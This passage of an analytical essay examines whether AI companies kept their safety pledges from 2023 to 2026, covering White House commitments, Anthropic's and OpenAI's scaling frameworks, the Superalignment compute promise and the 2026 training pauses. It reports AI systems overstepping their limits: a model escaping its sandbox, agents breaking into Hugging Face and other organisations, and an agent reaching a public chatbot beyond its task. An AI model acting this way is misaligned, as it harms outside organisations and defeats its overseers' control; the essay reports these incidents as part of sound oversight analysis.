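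The eight commitments came eleven weeks after the meeting. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that some important officials regarded the first releases of generative AI as reckless, and that the White House hoped the pledges would help it catch up. The administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies therefore had reason to show that they could behave responsibly without a law. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that pledges like these could reduce the pressure for government regulation if the companies kept them in good faith.

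The extinction statement fits this pattern less well. It came from a non-profit rather than a government, and the laboratory leaders who signed it were spreading alarm as much as responding to it. Some of the public pressure on the companies began with what their leaders had said. Kahn reported that students who picketed Altman's talk in London that May quoted his warning that AGI could mean "lights out for all of us".

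#### What existed before

The second premise is wrong about the companies' practices. OpenAI's eight months of safety work on GPT-4 must have started around July 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before the White House summoned the company. If the six months that testers reported spending with the model ran until its release, their work also began before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI was already using outside red-teamers well before it promised to do so.

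Internal review began even earlier. Microsoft and OpenAI set up their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, and Google had judged Meena against its AI principles. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that many established companies already hired independent testers and that some published papers on the risks of their work. Anthropic likewise described its ASL-2 measures as its current standards.

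A public promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful, because a company can quietly drop a practice nobody knows about. The public did not learn for years that Microsoft had bypassed the joint board in India. Microsoft would have taken a bigger risk by skipping the board's rules if they had been public.

The premise is much more accurate for thresholds. No frontier developer seems to have published a policy before 2023 that said which test results would make it stop training a model. But some of the ideas behind such policies were older. Anthropic's method of measuring progress between tests drew on scaling laws, which several of its founders had described in January 2020. The company modelled its commitments on a framework that Paul Christiano, formerly a safety researcher at OpenAI, was developing with ARC Evals, a group that tests whether models can act autonomously.

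On 25 May 2023, three weeks after the White House meeting, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits published a joint paper. They listed nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and wanted outside experts to assess a model before its release, according to Kahn. People at three rival companies are unlikely to have planned, written and cleared the paper in three weeks, so they had probably started before the government asked for anything, though perhaps not before ChatGPT.

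#### Creating a promise and fixing its date

The third premise is the hardest to check because it is about what companies would have done without pressure. Pressure can lead a company to make a promise it would never have made otherwise, or it can affect only the timing of a promise the company would have made anyway. If the company was already working on what it later promised, that suggests pressure affected only the timing, whereas a lack of earlier interest in the terms suggests that pressure produced the promise.

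The White House commitments almost certainly exist because of government pressure. The effect of that pressure is clearest at Meta. Its leaders hadn't signed the extinction statement, and its chief executive had dismissed such fears for years, but in July the company promised to test whether new models could replicate themselves or help with weapons. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the commitments came closer to describing what they already did.

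The promises only partly explain the Frontier Model Forum. The companies had just promised to set up or join such a body, which explains the timing. But Kahn reported that Google's Kent Walker had asked in May for legal protection so that companies could discuss safety without breaking competition law. Google evidently wanted such talks already, and a request from the White House may have made them feel safer.

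Anthropic's own explanation for its scaling policy is ambiguous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company praised the British government for advocating such policies, agreed that they were important and said it wanted every frontier developer to have one. It then wrote, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the government's request or to Anthropic's own belief in such policies.

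The summit probably helped determine when Anthropic published its policy, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic had one. By September the company had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for dangerous biological knowledge, worked with outside evaluators on autonomy and begun to strengthen its security. It had also held Claude back from release in 2022, when no government was asking it to.

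OpenAI cited the July commitments in its Preparedness Framework, but they didn't require danger thresholds or any limit on training, so they can't explain the framework's most important parts. OpenAI also credited organisations that had published responsible scaling policies and encouraged others to follow. Anthropic's example is therefore a more likely source for those parts, which would make the framework a small success for the "race to the top". After its board crisis, OpenAI also had an obvious reason to reassure people.

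All seven companies that signed in July faced pressure from the same White House and much the same public. By the end of 2023, only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published frameworks that tied the results of dangerous-capability tests to a halt in training. Google, Microsoft and Meta were richer and could have afforded a pause more easily. If pressure alone had produced such promises, these three companies should have made them too.

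## Whether the promises were kept

By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had written down which test results would make them stop developing or deploying a model. But they could revise these rules, which makes it hard to say whether they kept their promises.

A company breaks a promise if the conditions it set are met and it doesn't do what it said it would. It can avoid this by changing the promise before the conditions are met and then following the new version. It can also do what it literally promised but defeat the purpose, for example by publishing a safety report months after people have started using the model.

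Rewriting a promise isn't always a bad sign. A company should replace a test if it discovers that the test measures nothing useful. A change looks worse if the company loosens a rule shortly before the rule would have worked against its interests, or doesn't explain why.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the eight White House commitments by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no items, each worded as in the original text. They scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined that July. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in each company's own publications and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point for an item only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

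OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Inflection, the other company that signed in July 2023, got 37%. The average for all 16 was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, so a company could do everything it had promised and still score badly. These figures therefore don't mean that OpenAI broke 17% of its promises. The signatories did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't match the individual scores.) Some of those companies may have good security but not describe it publicly because the details could help thieves.

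Wang and colleagues scored generously in other places. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't make any. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even when they were doing something else that contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

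Some of the zero scores are hard to excuse. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so companies have every reason to advertise one, yet half of them scored zero on that commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for all the dangers listed in the first commitment, and Google and Inflection were the only companies that could show they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

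The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group was already closer to doing what the commitments described. That fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which had promised the White House little that was new to them. A high score is decent evidence that a company does what it promised, but it doesn't show that the promise changed its behavior.

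### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The promise that came closest to being plainly broken was OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the work in a new team called Superalignment.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the same week in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. A few days later Fortune, citing about six people who knew the team's work, reported that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had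 promised it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI owed the team 20 units over four years, or an average of five a year. If the company's total then grew to 1,000 units, the team's 20 units would be 2% of it. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise with a small share of its computing power, which makes the reported refusals look worse.

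OpenAI could argue that a slow first year didn't by itself break the promise, because it hadn't said it would spread the computing power evenly, but it closed the team after ten months, with more than three years to go. It could also count alignment research by other teams towards the total, since it had pledged the computing power to a problem as well as to a team. OpenAI never published figures that could have settled the matter. The case against it rests on Leike's posts and anonymous sources, but their accounts agree, and Leike led the team.

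### Anthropic's rewritten policy

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third, so that it would understand the next level of danger before getting close to it. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, to the newly released Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the same day that the company's safety policy, which Anthropic had updated a week earlier, did not contain the promised definition.

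An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that an October 2024 revision had redefined each level as a set of protections. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had originally promised both thresholds and tests to give early warning of them, and that the policy included only the thresholds, in general terms.

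Anthropic rewrote this promise seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, when the promise did not yet apply. The company published a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed the change, but its main list of changes didn't mention it. Anthropic could also have argued that the old promise still didn't apply, because it had adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution without concluding that the model needed them. That precaution counts in its favour, because it had promised in 2023 to have such protections ready for a dangerous model and put them in place before it was sure it had one.

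The spokesperson said Anthropic could not change the policy whenever it liked, because the board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the trust was behind schedule in appointing directors. According to TIME, it was supposed to have appointed three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, and in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.

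A much larger change came with version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If Anthropic stops alone while several companies are level with it, the others carry on, and the most dangerous models may come from developers who take less care. But under the exception, the promise no longer applies in a close race, when a company is most tempted to skip safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy was valuable largely because the company had refused to use its rivals as an excuse. The new reasoning resembles Altman's 2015 argument for starting OpenAI.

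Anthropic again changed the promise before breaking it, and this time did so openly. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often contain information that is embarrassing for the company or very alarming. Anthropic gave up a rule that might have stopped it and took on a duty to tell people more, which is useful to outsiders only if they can act on the information.

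### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It does not seem to have announced that it has used the clause.

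The conditions make this clause better than unconditional permission to copy competitors. But the least careful developer can now lower the standard for OpenAI, and if every company adopted the same rule, one reckless release could loosen all their policies at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warned about this problem after finding that several companies measure their own risks against their competitors'.

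#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for hacking, the highest level in the framework. It paused all internal work on the model except work that met stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the critical rating, its first for any model. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

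The framework let OpenAI lower a model's score by restricting who used it, although someone who skimmed the document in December 2023 would probably have expected a critical model to stay in the laboratory. With Astra, the company gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities and trained the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests.

The rating therefore affected what OpenAI did, and the release can be read as consistent with the text. Whether the release also served the text's purpose depends on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI both designed them and judged them good enough. In 2022, users got around ChatGPT's refusals within days. OpenAI's safeguards are much better now, but so is the model, and a critical rating means that a failure would be far more serious than producing offensive text.

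### Google's late report

Google had promised to publish reports on its new models, but in late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, without a safety report. It published the first report weeks later, and Obsolete called it "light on details". Google explained that the March version was experimental, a term it had also used for Bard in 2023.

The White House commitment set no deadline, so Google arguably complied with its wording. But people who want to know whether a model is dangerous need the report when they start using the model. OpenAI had also been late, publishing its report on GPT-4o about three months after releasing the model.

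### What the later frameworks require

By 2025 many more companies had safety frameworks. Twelve published one after a 2024 government summit in Seoul, where companies had promised to. Stelling and her co-authors, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored these frameworks on 65 criteria based on how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

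They also calculated that a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A company can't easily call a stronger promise impractical when a competitor has already made it.

| Part of the framework | Best practice from all 12 combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks the decision | 75% | 20% |
| What the company does about a risk | 54% | 21% |
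| How it looks for risks | 47% | 16% |
| How it measures them and sets limits | 39% | 17% |

The largest gap is in the part about decisions, which needs no scientific breakthrough. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, but only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. The low scores for measuring risk are easier to forgive, because nobody knows how to do that well for AI yet.

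The study also helps explain why so few companies have clearly broken a promise. In many of the frameworks, companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and leave it unclear who has the final say. A company that has promised only to consider pausing can keep that promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat.

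The researchers scored whether a commitment was present in a framework, not how good it was. A company might behave much better or much worse than its framework requires. The researchers also conceded that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Anthropic's 34% is poor by the standards of a nuclear power station, but it doesn't measure how likely the company is to cause a disaster.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index was meant to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Its seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while Musk's company xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI received a failing grade, as did the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Four of the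 leading companies had weakened their pause pledges, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

Several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, are well known for their alarm about advanced AI, and a less worried panel might have given higher grades. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral also objected that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because the customers of those companies add the safeguards themselves. These problems cast little doubt on the finding about pause pledges, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

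### The pauses of 2026

Although companies had weakened their promises to pause, the two leading developers both paused in the second half of 2026.

#### OpenAI

In August, OpenAI became the first company to pause training, suspending one kind for its newest models for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company was moving resources to safety. In July, OpenAI had admitted that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face.

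In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Infocom relayed a TechCrunch report that linked this pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent assigned a training task had gained access to a public chatbot. Later that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

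Incidents forced the two pauses in training. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop training and look for the fault, whatever it thinks about the risk of human extinction. It deserves some credit for pausing, but less than a company that pauses because an engineer is worried.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, since the company already had a model and a release date. But the model may not have been ready to sell, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions any more than safety researchers do. Google's refusal to release LaMDA raised the same doubt, which is just as hard to settle here.

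It is also hard to tell how much the pauses set the companies back. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure and didn't specify how long the pause had lasted. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that about ten days before the pause, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could serve existing ones. A company that suspends training can use some of the idle computers to serve customers. This doesn't make the pause a sham, but it may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have a year earlier.

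#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision.

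Anthropic's delay seems a much clearer case of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, though it isn't completely independent of the year's incidents. In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Even if Amodei is right that no particular incident caused the delay, the summer's incidents may have changed his idea of what counted as safe enough.

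Amodei said the delay resulted from a recent decision to require a higher standard before training the next generation of models, so it didn't fulfil an old promise either. Anthropic had given up its unconditional pledge to pause nine months earlier. It slowed down even though, by his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This was more than its policy seems to have required. The same people could decide differently next time without breaking any rule, so it would be a mistake to rely on this happening again.

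A six-week pause is meaningful if Amodei is right about the race, because a company three months ahead would give up half its lead. However, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) highlighted a note to the essay in which he acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some of the delay.

A few weeks earlier, the non-profit evaluator METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, Anthropic would have made about 50% more progress in six months than at the previous year's pace, even if all progress had stopped for six weeks.

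Readers of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued over whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, since they don't know the company's schedule. Another replied that Anthropic was making other sacrifices at the same time, which is the better argument. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced the delay without moving its best engineers.

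Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", though the company had kept releasing updated versions of its best models in the preceding months.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had been a listed company for only 11 days, but its share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show what shareholders were thinking, and the price had fallen a long way since the first day. But the rise suggests that a public company can announce a short delay without its share price falling. It also makes the delay weaker evidence of sincerity than if Amodei had lost a few billion dollars that day.

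#### Whether rivals followed

A pause by one company does the most good if others join it. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, although Siddiqui expected the laboratories to struggle to agree. A few hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November, OpenAI published a statement in which it proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities and said developers should prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. It didn't announce a delay to match Anthropic's. Altman marked ChatGPT's anniversary by calling the original version a "bumbling preview" and saying that he had more reservations about the next four years, the Free Press Journal reported.

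OpenAI complained in the statement that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Amodei had compared this problem to a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies had by then experienced it themselves. OpenAI published a measure of how well its successive models predict text, intended as a first step towards a common way to measure progress. But its chief scientist admitted that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

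Rivals were more willing to copy a promise about inspection. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI soon promised the same, and an agreement that several companies signed at the White House that month recommended similar steps. This is a good example of Amodei's "race to the top", but the promise, like others before it, shrank in practice. thezvi welcomed the evaluators but wrote that neither company was giving them the full access it had promised, because each had trade secrets to protect.

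Anthropic's new limit on using AI to build better AI shows the same caution about going first. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model in research to improve its successors. Anthropic will experiment with a wait of only 14 days. That is more than any law requires, and the company could lengthen it later. But the difference is a fair measure of how far Anthropic will restrict itself while its competitors don't have to.

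### Promises that became law

Amodei accepted that companies' voluntary promises were not enough, because one developer could still harm the public by ignoring the standards that all the others followed. A few of the 2023 promises have since gained some legal force.

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. In California, a law called SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a framework, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is a small sum for Anthropic, which raised about $80 billion when it listed on the stock market. Stelling and her co-authors noted that it is also unclear what would count as a violation.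 A framework full of phrases such as "may consider" is hard to violate.

California's SB 53 addresses the simplest failure, in which a company publishes a safety policy and then ignores it. It does less to stop a company from rewriting its policy, since the company still chooses most of what the policy requires. A company can also write one policy for the regulator and keep another for itself. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the company's best-known promises may still have no legal force.

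None of these laws requires a company to give a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, or to keep a promise to pause that it has already deleted. The FRONTIER Act, which deals with outside evaluators, was still only a proposal in the House of Representatives in September 2026. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that evaluators alone would not be enough, and that someone must also have the power to make a company fix what they find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).
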